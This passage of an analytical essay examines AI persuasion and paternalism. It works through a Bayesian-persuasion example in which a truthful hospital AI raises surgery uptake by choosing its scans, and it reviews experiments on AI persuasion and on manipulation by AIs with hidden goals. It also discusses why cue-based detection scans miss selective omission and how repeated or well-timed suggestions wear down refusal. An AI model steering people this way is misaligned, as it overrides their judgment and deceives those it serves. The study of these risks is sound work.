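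Lichtenberg (2016), in *For Your Own Good*, doubts that a definition of manipulation will help much. She thinks the practices people call manipulation share only a family resemblance, and that it is more useful to ask whether each one has features that should trouble us. She may be right about the default and the selected truths, since the verdict on each is much the same whichever process test one uses. Definitions matter more for the frightening story, where the verdict changes with the test.

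### Everyone selects

A rule against choosing which truths to tell would be impossible to follow strictly, because nobody can say everything. Lichtenberg describes an experiment in which researchers showed Ethiopian villagers documentaries about people from the same region who had escaped poverty through hard work and careful decisions. Six months later, the viewers had higher aspirations, and the films had small positive effects on their saving and their children's schooling. The films were true, but the researchers could have made equally true ones about people who had tried and failed. Lichtenberg finds it peculiar to insist that they should have shown those too.

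She also retells a story by the lawyer William Simon, who was defending a Mrs Jones, a Black housekeeper in her sixties charged with leaving the scene of a minor traffic accident. Mrs Jones had to decide whether to accept a plea deal. Simon refused to decide for her and went through the advantages and then the disadvantages. He finished by saying that the deal would probably do her no practical harm, but "it wouldn't be total justice", and she was ready to turn it down. A more experienced colleague then went over the same considerations, but put the disadvantages of a trial last, said slightly more about the remote possibility of jail and left out the remark about justice. Mrs Jones then accepted the deal.

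Both lawyers told her the truth and tried to help, and neither was indifferent to her reasons. By Tarsney's test, one of them may still have led her away from the choice she would have endorsed, but nobody knows which.

### How far the truth can steer a rational patient

A truthful AI could steer even a patient who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the AI chose what to tell her, as Kamenica and Gentzkow showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth, while a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to carry out but must report the result honestly. Tadepalli, an economist, later applied the model to worries about persuasive AI.

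We can apply the same numbers to a hospital. Suppose an operation has a 0.3 probability of suiting a patient, given her own aims, and she will accept it if she thinks the probability is at least 0.5. The AI knows whether the operation suits her, but its designers value long life so highly that they want everyone to have it.

If the AI says nothing, she refuses, because 0.3 is less than 0.5. If it always discloses whether the operation suits the patient, 30 per cent of patients accept. But it could follow a different rule. It recommends the operation to every patient whom it suits, and also to some whom it doesn't suit, with probability *x*. When a patient hears a recommendation, the probability that the operation suits her is

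0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*x*).

This is at least 0.5 as long as *x* is no more than 3/7. So the AI sets *x* at 3/7. Among 100 patients, the results are:

| | Operation suits her | Operation doesn't suit her | Her response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends it | 30 | 30 | Accepts |
| AI doesn't recommend it | 0 | 40 | Refuses |

Acceptance rises from 30 per cent to 60 per cent. Every patient knows the rule, and those who hear a recommendation correctly conclude that there is an even chance that the operation suits them. The AI can't raise acceptance any further if patients are rational. Their estimates of the chance that the operation suits them must average 30 per cent across the whole group, and everyone who accepts must put that chance at 50 per cent or more, so at most 60 per cent can accept.

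The patients gain nothing from the AI's advice. If it had said nothing, all 100 would have refused, and 70 would have been right. Under the AI's rule, 70 are still right: the 30 who suit the operation and accept, and the 40 who refuse. With full disclosure, all 100 would have been right.

A patient might object that recommending an operation the AI knows is wrong for her is close to lying, but the AI can get the same result without recommending anything. It could order a scan that comes out positive for every patient whom the operation suits and for 3/7 of the others, instead of a better scan that would separate the two groups perfectly. It would then report each result accurately and explain how often the scan is wrong. It would never learn which patients with positive results the operation doesn't suit, so it wouldn't be hiding this from them.

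This version is hard to class as manipulation by most of the tests. The patient knows what the AI is doing, reasons correctly and believes only what her evidence supports. It may not count as manipulation under Tarsney's test either, because the result of the better scan isn't available information if nobody has run that scan. The AI fails only the indifference test, because it chose the scan based on how many patients would accept rather than what the scan would tell them.

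An AI that was banned from making false statements could still steer people through its choice of what to investigate, even if it had to explain its methods and its listeners made no mistakes. A superhuman system that did most of a hospital's research would have considerable power to steer people this way.

Truthfulness still limits the AI in this example. If it could lie and patients believed it, all 100 would accept instead of 60. The limit also depends on how sure patients want to be. If they insisted on a probability of 0.9, no more than a third would accept, barely more than under full disclosure. Robertson found that a prosecutor still benefits from persuasion when the judge is extremely averse to losses such as a wrongful conviction, as long as the prosecutor doesn't underestimate that aversion.

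The AI also has to know what its patients believe beforehand. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025) considers an inexperienced prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40 per cent of defendants. If the judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5, the share of guilty defendants could be anywhere from about 20 to 70 per cent, so the prosecutor can't simply calculate the best investigation. A superhuman AI with the hospital's records would seldom know so little.

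The AI must also be bound to its rule, and patients must believe that it is. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* examines what happens when someone may have interfered with a report and the reader can't tell. If the patient thought there was an even chance that somebody had set the AI to recommend the operation to everyone, the chance that a recommended operation suited her would be at most 46 per cent. She would ignore the recommendation, and the AI would lose all its influence. Real patients don't calculate like this. They may trust an AI they should doubt, and it could then persuade far more than 60 in 100.

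Above all, the patient in the example can't ask questions. If she could ask whether a better scan existed, and the AI had to answer truthfully, she could insist on having it. Tarsney reports that Owain Evans and colleagues suggested using truthful AI this way, by asking it whether an impartial auditor would find its last statement misleading. Tarsney thinks this is useful but not enough. People reading an advertisement or a political message often have no chance to ask, and a capable AI might win so much trust that the patient never thinks to ask about another scan.

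## How strongly can AI steer people now, and by what means?

It takes experiments to find out how far an AI can influence real people, who don't always behave like the perfectly rational patient in a model. The obvious baseline for the results is the ordinary nudge, which usually has a weak effect.

In *The effectiveness of nudging* (2022), Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 400 measured effects and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations, enough to put the average nudged person ahead of about two in three people in the comparison group. Later that year, Maier and colleagues corrected for publication bias and the average fell to 0.04, which would put that person ahead of barely more than half the comparison group. They added that the effects varied widely, so some nudges may work well even if the average one does almost nothing.

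DellaVigna and Linos avoided much of this problem in *RCTs to Scale* (2022) by collecting all the trials run by two American nudge units, which are teams that test nudges for governments. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, the nudges raised the share of people who did the desired thing by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in published academic studies. The units mostly changed letters and messages. Defaults can be much stronger, as automatic pension enrolment showed, because they also determine what happens to people who do nothing.

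### AI against expert persuaders

Conversation with an AI seems to move people much further than a reworded letter does. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with someone who argued for it, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. An effect of eight points means that average agreement ended eight points higher than in this comparison group, not that eight in 100 people changed sides.

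| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The experts were skilled and had good reason to try hard. The tournament performers were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers.

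Coaching raised the debaters' effect by only one point, which could be chance. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. The 4.1 points in the table is the AI's lead over the coached debaters in the same experiment. Before the coaching, its lead on the same measure was 6.0 points.

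The researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect separately, because averages could hide a few very persuasive individuals. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, below the AI's average of 13.9. Among people who had opposed a policy at the start, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group.

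### Why the AI won

The AI wrote an average of 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it lost its advantage and tied with the coached debaters.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute this to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in average effect. Once the researchers allowed for it, they found no clear difference between humans and AI. Slowing the AI also lowered people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of enjoyment and of how well the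 AI understood them fell by about half as much.

However, the number of claims cannot be the whole explanation. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by 54 per cent, or about 1.6 per conversation, which implies a rise from roughly three to between four and five. They then tied with an AI that was making 12. Their claims must have been more persuasive on average than the AI's, or they must have been doing something else persuasive that was not counted. Slowing the AI also changed both the speed and the length of its replies, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the claims from the effects of other features of a long, fast reply.

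More claims might persuade people for at least three reasons. Each claim might add a little weight, as evidence should. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. The data fit all three explanations, but only the first looks much like rational persuasion, in which people can examine the reasons and reject them. At 37 claims in 14 minutes, people have about 23 seconds to examine each one.

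People were also poor at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

The persuasion measured in these experiments may not have respected the patient's judgment. The researchers assigned the AI a position and told it to argue by giving information, because earlier work had found that this persuades people. By Klenk's indifference test, an AI that picks facts because they persuade is manipulating people, even if every fact is true.

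Tailoring messages to individuals, which critics of AI nudging fear most, has so far mattered less than how models are trained and prompted. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes three earlier experiments in which researchers tested how well 19 models could persuade 76,977 people on 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better prompts up to 27 per cent. The researchers concluded that both were likely to matter more than personalisation or larger models. Other studies have found bigger gains from matching messages to people's personalities, so it is still unclear how much tailoring matters.

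### Giving real money

People lose nothing by changing their rating of a policy. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

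Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more and those who talked to the AI about 21 pence more. The AI mainly persuaded donors to give larger amounts. It raised the share of people who gave anything by only six percentage points more than the canvassers did.

This experiment is the closest of the four to a paternalist's task, because the AI had to get people to act. But the sum was small, and giving to charity benefits someone else. A patient deciding about heart surgery has much more at stake and probably has stronger views.

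### Counting manipulative cues

A hospital might scan its AI's messages for guilt trips and scare tactics to prevent manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), tested how well such a scan would work in a study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, who made choices about public policy, investments or food supplements.

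Some participants talked to the company's Gemini 3 Pro model, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to favour the riskier of two funds. In one version, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. In another, they told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A comparison group read cards with arguments for one side instead of talking to an AI.

The researchers looked for eight cues:

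- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other people or groups
- making someone doubt their surroundings
- making someone doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

They counted these cues only in the policy conversations, using another AI model as the judge. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 per cent of responses when the model had been told to manipulate and in 8.8 per cent when it had not.

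On policy, both versions of the model changed minds more than the cards did. Their results did not differ significantly from each other, even though one version used cues less than a third as often as the other. Results on the other topics were less consistent. The model with manipulative instructions was better at strengthening people's existing views about the investments and at reversing their preferences about the supplements. Without those instructions, the model strengthened people's views about the supplements less often than the cards did.

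Conversations containing appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to end with people changing their beliefs or taking the intended action, while those that maligned others or cast doubt on people's surroundings were more likely to end in changed beliefs. These are only correlations. For example, appeals to guilt might be more common when people are already resisting persuasion.

The list also leaves out telling only selected truths, one of the simplest ways to steer someone. An AI that never told the heart patient about the three months of exhaustion would have used none of the eight cues, so a scan for them would flag none of its messages, even though the missing fact might have changed her decision. To find an omission, someone has to compare what the AI told her with what she needed to know.

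*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result with everyday questions about topics like loneliness, investing and privacy. The researchers ran four existing methods of detecting manipulation or persuasion on 1,035 people's conversations with an AI, and the scores did not track how far people's beliefs had moved.

The same researchers asked AI models to predict those changes directly. The predictions had a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.5 with the actual changes, so they accounted for roughly 9 to 25 per cent of the variation. This is better than guessing, but far short of how well a superhuman adviser might know each person.

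In some of these conversations, the AI's hidden aim was to benefit people. Shen and colleagues note that steering someone away from a considered personal choice might be good for society but still paternalistic towards that person. A benevolent aim also doesn't make the influence easier to detect.

### A hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. People rated all four before and after talking to an AI based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns.

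One AI had instructions to help the user. A second had a secret target, which was one of the harmful options. It earned 100 points if the user chose the target, 50 if the user chose another harmful option and none if the user chose the good one. A third had the same secret target and a list of manipulation strategies from psychology.

In the shopping problems, people moved to a harmful option in about 60 per cent of cases with either manipulative AI. With the helpful AI, the rate was 28 per cent in the paper's results section but 36 per cent in its abstract. In the emotional problems, the rate was about 42 per cent with the manipulative AIs and 13 per cent with the helpful one. The list of strategies made no significant difference to how often people switched.

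Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm, even without sophisticated tactics. That may be slightly too strong. The AI that wasn't given a list of tactics still had the user's personality scores and was told to consider the weaknesses that went with them, which pushed it towards exploiting people.

Most people didn't notice much wrong. In the shopping problems, 87 per cent of those who talked to the manipulative AI without the list of tactics found it helpful, compared with 98 per cent for the honest assistant. About 13 per cent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 29 per cent for the AI with the list. So the extra tactics may have made the manipulation easier to notice without making it more effective.

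The products were fictional and unbranded, and nobody spent any money. People may defer to an AI more readily when a mistake has no consequences for them. But the experiment is directly relevant to the hospital, because an AI with a secret target of more operations would be in the same position as one with a secret target of more sales, even if the hospital chose the target out of concern for its patients.

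### People and a rational listener

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines how much an AI needs to understand someone to persuade them. In the study's game, a persuader wants a listener to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The persuader has all the information about the proposals, while the listener has only some of it.

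The persuader can win the game only by revealing the right facts and withholding others. If the listener hears nothing new, he stays with a proposal that the persuader doesn't want, and if he hears everything, he switches to another that the persuader doesn't want. In half of the games, the persuader could see what the listener knew and valued, while in the rest the persuader had to ask.

The first listener was a simple program that followed its assigned values and ignored rhetoric. OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, was good at using information about the listener's state of mind but bad at getting it. When persuaders had to ask for this information, o3 won 6 per cent of games and humans won 29 per cent. When they were given it, o3 won 65 per cent and humans won 22 per cent.

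The researchers then replaced the program that played the listener with people, and gave them values to follow. o3 now won 51 per cent of the games in which it had to ask, although it asked fewer than one question in every two games. It revealed more than twice as many facts as the human persuaders did. The researchers calculated that if the program had received the same messages, o3 would have won only 2 per cent of games.

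Much of what moved people may have been ordinary cooperation, rather than o3 getting around their reason. Human persuaders showed the same gap, winning 34 per cent of games with messages that would have moved the program only 2 per cent of the time. The listeners also almost never made a worse choice than the program would have. They made the same choice in 61 per cent of games, an equally good one in 20 per cent and a better one in 19 per cent. The program always kept its first choice in a tie, whereas people could help the persuader without making themselves worse off. People also volunteered information that the program gave only when asked.

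In the last experiment, listeners used their own values. When o3 could see survey answers showing what they cared about, it won 94 per cent of games, compared with 43 per cent when it couldn't. This is the best hint in these studies of what an AI might gain by knowing someone well, but the 94 per cent comes from only 18 games, and the difference stops being significant when the researchers put back some of the many games they had excluded.

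### Ordinary chats, and the missing nudges

In all of these experiments, the AI was told to persuade people, but most people who ask a chatbot for advice haven't asked to be persuaded. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated 6,000 conversations on marketing, politics, mental health and general explanations, using five AI models and questions adapted from Reddit. Without any instruction to persuade, the models used at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 turns. Only 63 per cent of popular human replies to the same questions did.

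The figure is less dramatic than it sounds because the list of 40 techniques includes logical argument, which appeared in 69 per cent of the AI's turns, and encouragement. It would be difficult to give useful advice without either. The users were simulated, so the study could count techniques but not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

When told to be persuasive, the models more often framed their answers to favour one side, and they invited the user to reflect in under 4 per cent of turns, down from about 21 per cent. A hospital could therefore check how often its AI asks patients to think a decision over, as well as looking for threats and flattery.

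The models used framing in about a third of their ordinary turns, and it is also the closest this research comes to nudging proper. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish nudging from manipulation but don't measure nudging, and none of the other experiments let an AI set a default or rearrange a form for each person. The results therefore show only what an AI can do by talking, and not, for example, how many patients would keep an appointment because an AI had chosen which box to pre-tick for each of them.

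A hospital could test the strength of personalised nudging fairly easily with a low-stakes choice, such as the time of a routine check-up. It could give half of its patients a standard form and let an AI choose the form's layout for each patient in the other half. If the AI's layouts led only one or two more patients in 100 to choose the intended time, personalised nudging would be a minor worry. If they led 30 more to do so, Sunstein's assurance that people can always opt out would need much closer examination.

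### Outside the experiment

Persuasion that works in a paid study may achieve much less elsewhere, and its effects can fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 from the policy experiments answered, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. When they offered people from the donation experiment a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

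AI persuasion is also limited by how much attention people will give it. The participants were paid about £12 an hour to take part. If a political campaign persuaded five voters in 100 to spend 15 minutes with its AI, and each moved by 12.9 points, the average across all 100 would rise by about 0.6 points at first. Months later, the rise would be only 0.1 points. A campaign that reached ten times as many people with a much weaker message might do better.

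*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) raises the more general doubt that AI might add little to the best human messages, because advertisers, political campaigns and governments have long been refining their methods. The newer experiments largely answer this doubt for live text conversation, where the AI beat every kind of expert tested. But those experts had to type each reply during the conversation and could not paste in prepared text. A team of copywriters with a month to perfect one message might have done better.

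The experts were also strangers to the people they were persuading, so no debater in the study had the advantage of a doctor who has treated someone for ten years. The results don't show how people respond to a human voice or to someone they meet in person.

These doubts apply more to mass politics than to the hospital. The heart patient comes to the AI herself, wants its help and reads what it writes. If she agrees to the operation on Tuesday and has it on Thursday, it hardly matters that the AI's effect on her opinion would have faded by the spring. A short-lived influence can do the most in one-off decisions that nobody can undo, and many of the cases paternalists favour are of this kind. Knowing the subject may not protect her much, either. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

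An AI that someone talks to every day might also renew its influence before it fades. Nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, and the follow-up can't settle it. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) reports on AISI research with nearly 100,000 participants, some of whom the researchers followed over time. People gradually sought more of an AI's company but enjoyed it less, and AI with moderately relationship-seeking behaviour created the strongest attachment. A patient attached to her AI in this way might follow its advice because she felt she would be disappointing it otherwise, even if its arguments were weak.

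### Beyond the best humans

All of this evidence comes from AI that is not superhuman in the full sense used here, but AI has already passed the human range in one narrow respect, persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a new persuader from any of their human groups would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of beating the AI's average. This suggests that the best human persuaders were not close to a natural limit.

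Writing faster would probably not make the AI much more persuasive. It already sent people between six and seven messages averaging 294 words, or about 1,900 words in total. Reading that much takes around eight minutes at a typical speed, and the whole conversation lasted about 14 minutes. The study's figures also suggest diminishing returns. Going from about 12 claims to 37 went with a gain of 4.2 points, and from about three to 37 with a gain of 6.0. Each doubling of the number of claims therefore went with a gain of roughly two points, and another doubling would leave people almost no time to answer.

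A superhuman system would have to gain its extra power in another way, most obviously by choosing its arguments better. If long lists work because they include the one argument that appeals to a particular person, an AI that could predict that argument would need only that one. It might then seem less like a salesman and more like a thoughtful friend who asks one good question. Present systems seem to be poor at this. They predict changes of belief only moderately well, and o3 asked its listeners almost no questions. So far, these systems have succeeded mostly because they know a great deal about the subject, even though they know little about the person.

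Better knowledge of people may not make an AI irresistible. People notice pressure and push back, and an approach that wins over one person can annoy the next. In the LessWrong discussion *slightly super persuasion will do*, one writer points out that persuasion often depends on more than words, since the same words have different effects coming from a large, frightening man, a small child or an AI. Persuasion is also harder to practise than chess. A chess program can play itself millions of times, but an AI learning what changes a patient's mind about surgery has to wait for real patients or rely on simulated ones that may not behave like them.

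But an AI used by hundreds of millions of people would have more real conversations to learn from in a day than any canvasser has in a lifetime. A writer in another online discussion, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, expects that a powerful AI could also target a person's close allies and social media, and so shape almost everything the person sees. The writer doubts that the truth would win out, because people have a poor record of abandoning beliefs that many trusted or intelligent people around them share.

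The experiments reported here put one AI in one text window for a few minutes, usually with a stranger who could close it and ask somebody else. Under those conditions, 52 per cent of the people who began by opposing a policy still did not support it after the AI made its case. The heart patient could close the window too, but the hospital's AI might also be writing her doctor's notes, her appointment reminders and the leaflet her daughter reads, and none of the experiments tested anything like that.

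## Is a choice still free if almost nobody resists the nudge?

Present AI systems persuade about half of the people who initially disagree with them, but a superhuman AI might persuade 99 in 100. By the cost test it would still be nudging, because it would have removed no options and threatened nobody. The heart patient could refuse her operation with one tap, but hardly any patient like her would, so the option to refuse would be a formality rather than proof that she was free.

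### What makes a nudge easy to resist

Defenders of nudging usually say that a nudge is acceptable because people can easily resist it. Thaler and Sunstein made this part of their definition, but the bioethicist Saghai points out in *Salvaging the concept of nudge* (2013) that they admitted having no clear account of what "easily avoided" means. Saghai proposes that an influence leaves a person free to choose if it keeps all her options in place and she could effortlessly resist it if she wanted to. To resist effortlessly, she must be able to notice the pressure and stop herself from giving in, and neither the influence nor her situation may make this much harder.

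Saghai uses the term "behavioural prod" for an influence that keeps every option open but is hard to resist. In one experiment, researchers gave participants a false memory by suggesting that they had loved asparagus the first time they tried it as children. Afterwards, the participants liked asparagus more and were willing to pay more for it. They could still choose any other vegetable, but they had no reason to resist a memory they believed was real. Saghai also considers a television advertisement for a medicine hard to resist if a monotonous voice reads out the side effects while the screen shows butterflies and happy people.

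Whether someone can easily resist also depends on the state she is in. Saghai lists time pressure, stress, fatigue, anxiety and submission to authority among the things that weaken resistance. A patient facing heart surgery may experience all five. So the same pre-ticked form could be a prod for that patient and a nudge for someone booking an eye test.

In *Nudging for Liberals*, Moles (2015) defends even some manipulative nudges on the grounds that they are easy to resist. He thinks manipulation is wrong partly because it subjects one person to another's will. If someone can resist a nudge with almost no effort, he argues, whatever she does still reflects her own will, and a government may use the nudge for a legitimate purpose.

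A person may not need to know about a nudge to resist it. In *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, De Marco and Douglas (2023) imagine a company whose chief executive secretly has the cafeteria put expensive, unhealthy snacks at eye level. Jacob, an employee, has avoided such food for years because he wants an athletic body. He looks for something healthier and takes it, never suspecting that anyone arranged the shelves to influence him. Saghai had already accepted, in a reply to his critics titled *The concept of nudge and its moral significance* (2013), that people can unconsciously detect a conflict with their own goals and that they often control themselves through habit.

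Jacob's habits protect him because the snacks plainly conflict with what he wants. An AI that knew him well could avoid the conflict, for instance by describing the pudding as ideal food for recovering after training. Saghai cites research suggesting that people rarely look further into a choice that feels right. Even noticing that something is wrong may not be enough. He describes a voter who senses that a campaign has spun its statistics but can't analyse them properly and may end up with a false belief anyway. Mathematicians could resist more easily, but faced with a superhuman AI, even they would be in the voter's position.

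### An argument that convinces everyone

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, in *Should ‘nudge’ be salvaged?*, asked whether people could easily resist an influence and yet almost never do so. They could, just as nearly everyone who follows Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes comes to believe it without being coerced. Saghai likewise distinguishes an irresistible argument from irresistible pressure. Wertheimer adds that there may be nothing wrong with an offer too good to refuse, if the person is happy to receive it.

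A nudge's high success rate doesn't by itself show whether people chose freely. If an operation were excellent for all patients by their own standards, the best result would be for all of them to accept it.

The proof is harmless because its power to convince depends on its being correct. A careful reader would stop at a false step. An argument that persuaded people equally well with the false step would not be working as a proof, even if its conclusion were true. By this standard, current AI persuasion looks doubtful, because in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, false claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones.

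### Do the people with reason to refuse still refuse?

This suggests that it is better to check whether people with reason to refuse still do so than to count refusals. The table illustrates this with invented figures. An AI steers 100 patients toward an operation that, judged by each patient's own aims, is good for 80 and bad for 20.

| What the influence does | Refusals among the 20 | Refusals among the 80 | Patients who accept |
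|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks patients' reasons | 18 | 0 | 82 |
| Moves the wrong people | 0 | 18 | 82 |
| Overrides nearly everyone | 1 | 0 | 99 |

If 18 of the 20 refuse, the influence leaves room for their reasons. If only one refuses, the influence works on the other 19 much as coercion would, because they have an operation that is bad for them by their own standards even though the form let them decline. A hospital that counted only acceptances could not tell the top row from the middle row. Even 99 acceptances would not prove that anything was wrong, because the AI would have passed perfectly if the operation had been good for those 99 patients and the remaining one had refused.

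Real nudges can resemble the middle row. Koralus cites evidence that calorie labels and warnings on sugary drinks have more effect on people who already have good self-control.

The test should also compare the result with what the 20 would have done without the AI. If 18 would have refused and only one now does, the AI has talked 17 people into something bad for them. If only two would have refused, because the rest had never heard about the long recovery, the main fault is that nobody told them.

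This test protects minorities better than Tarsney's definition of manipulation does when applied to a whole group. Suppose the AI moves 60 of the 80 toward the operation, along with 17 of the 20 who had reason to refuse it. Across the group, it tends to lead patients toward what they would endorse on reflection, yet it has overridden almost all of those 20.

Whether someone has resisted a nudge should depend on what it actually steers people towards, not on what its designer intended. In a blog post, De Marco describes a cafeteria manager who misreads a memo and puts the salad at eye level, believing that this will sell more pudding. A diner who takes the salad has resisted the manager's attempt to sell pudding, but not the layout, which favors salad. An AI's designers can make the same kind of mistake. If they trained it to keep patients satisfied and it ended up pushing surgery, the way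 to test whether patients can resist it would be to look at those with reason to refuse surgery.

A superhuman AI might also pass the test too easily. If it knew which group each patient belonged to, it could steer the 80 toward the operation and the 20 away from it. Everyone would make the right choice, but nobody would have resisted, and all 100 would depend on the AI being accurate and well-meaning. To find out whether they could have refused, somebody would have to see what they do when the AI steers them toward the wrong choice, as Jacob's employer did.

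A hospital could test whether people can resist an AI's nudges by using a harmless choice, such as when to have a check-up. It could ask volunteers which days they were free, then have the AI recommend a day that some of them had ruled out. If nearly all of those volunteers declined, they could probably still refuse this AI on small matters. If most of them rearranged their week, the hospital should not let the same AI steer anyone toward surgery.

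The test assumes that people have aims before the AI speaks to them. Wertheimer describes a man who worries little about his diabetes until he hears that it can cause impotence, and then wants to exercise. His wish changed because he learned a material fact, so it is fair to judge his choice by the new wish. That justification would not apply if an AI simply made him enjoy obeying it. Saghai concedes that his criterion doesn't apply to someone with no relevant preference, since she cannot wish to refuse. Sunstein describes such a person, a patient named Thomas who will be content with whichever treatment his doctor favours.

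### Asking again and again

An AI adviser can raise the same subject many times. Suppose the heart patient refuses the operation with probability 0.9 each time the AI suggests it, and each refusal is independent of the others. The probability that she refuses ten times in a row is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

She therefore has about a two-in-three chance of giving in at least once, even though she resists the influence nine times in ten. Someone who refused each suggestion with probability 0.99 would have less than a 3 per cent chance of refusing every daily suggestion for a year.

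Real refusals may not be independent. Perhaps 90 patients in 100 have a settled reason to refuse and always will, while the other ten accept at once. Then 90 patients would refuse the first suggestion, as in the calculation above, but all 90 would still be refusing after ten suggestions, instead of about 35. A one-off trial would give the same result in both cases, so it can't show how many patients would keep refusing suggestions from an AI they talk to every week.

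The AI can also choose when to make its suggestions. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) observes that the same person can be robust in one conversation and vulnerable in the next. If the patient refuses each suggestion with probability 0.9 on an ordinary day but only 0.5 after a sleepless night, she has a 0.25 chance of refusing two suggestions made after sleepless nights, which is lower than her chance of refusing ten made on ordinary days (about 0.35).

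Repetition is particularly unfair if the AI reopens the question after every refusal but treats the first acceptance as final. Doctors sometimes have good reason to ask a patient again, for example when the patient's condition has changed or a new treatment has appeared. An AI that asks someone for the tenth time with nothing new to tell them only makes it more likely that it will ask when they are too tired to refuse.

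Small influences can also build up without anyone noticing. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* reports a simulation in which artificial agents choose among four actions that are equally good in the long run. The value of each action drifts at random, and an AI gives the action it suggests an extra push that is only 1/200 as strong as the random changes. Over 10,000 steps, the agents come to rely on a single action.

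Such a weak push can matter partly because it always goes the same way, while random changes cancel out to some extent. The sum of 10,000 random changes is typically about √10,000, or 100, times the size of one change. Each push is only 1/200 the size of a random change, but 10,000 pushes add up to 50 times that size, half as much as the noise. If the agents then favour the action that is ahead, and the AI keeps suggesting it, the lead grows further.

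The agents' total reward also rose a great deal, so anyone who measured only their welfare would have called the AI a success. But in the simulation, a suggestion makes an option more valuable by assumption, and the agents, which resemble Thomas more than Jacob, have no lasting aims to weigh against the pushes.

### Years of good advice

In his essay for the Cosmos Institute, McCord uses Mill's idea that mental and moral powers "are improved only by being used" to describe how relying on an AI can become a ratchet. The better an AI's advice is compared with a person's own judgment, the more reasonable it is for her to defer to it. The more she defers, the less practice she gets, so the gap between her judgment and the AI's grows and deferring becomes even more reasonable. She makes no mistake at any step, but after ten years she may no longer be able to tell when she should opt out, even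 though she can still opt out of anything.

If McCord is right, a nudge can become harder to resist even if nobody changes it. In the illustration, 18 of the 20 patients with reason to refuse might do so in the AI's first year but only five in its tenth, even if the messages stayed the same. Jacob could ignore the snacks because he had spent years choosing his own food. Someone whose AI had planned every meal since childhood might never have formed the aim or the habit that protected Jacob.

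The best-known evidence is a field experiment on mathematics with nearly a thousand high school students, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). Students who could use ChatGPT solved 48 per cent more of the practice problems correctly than students who worked alone, but scored 17 per cent lower on a later test without it. According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, a third group used a version that gave hints instead of answers. They solved 127 per cent more practice problems than the students who worked alone and did about equally well on the test, so the hints prevented the harm without measurably improving learning.

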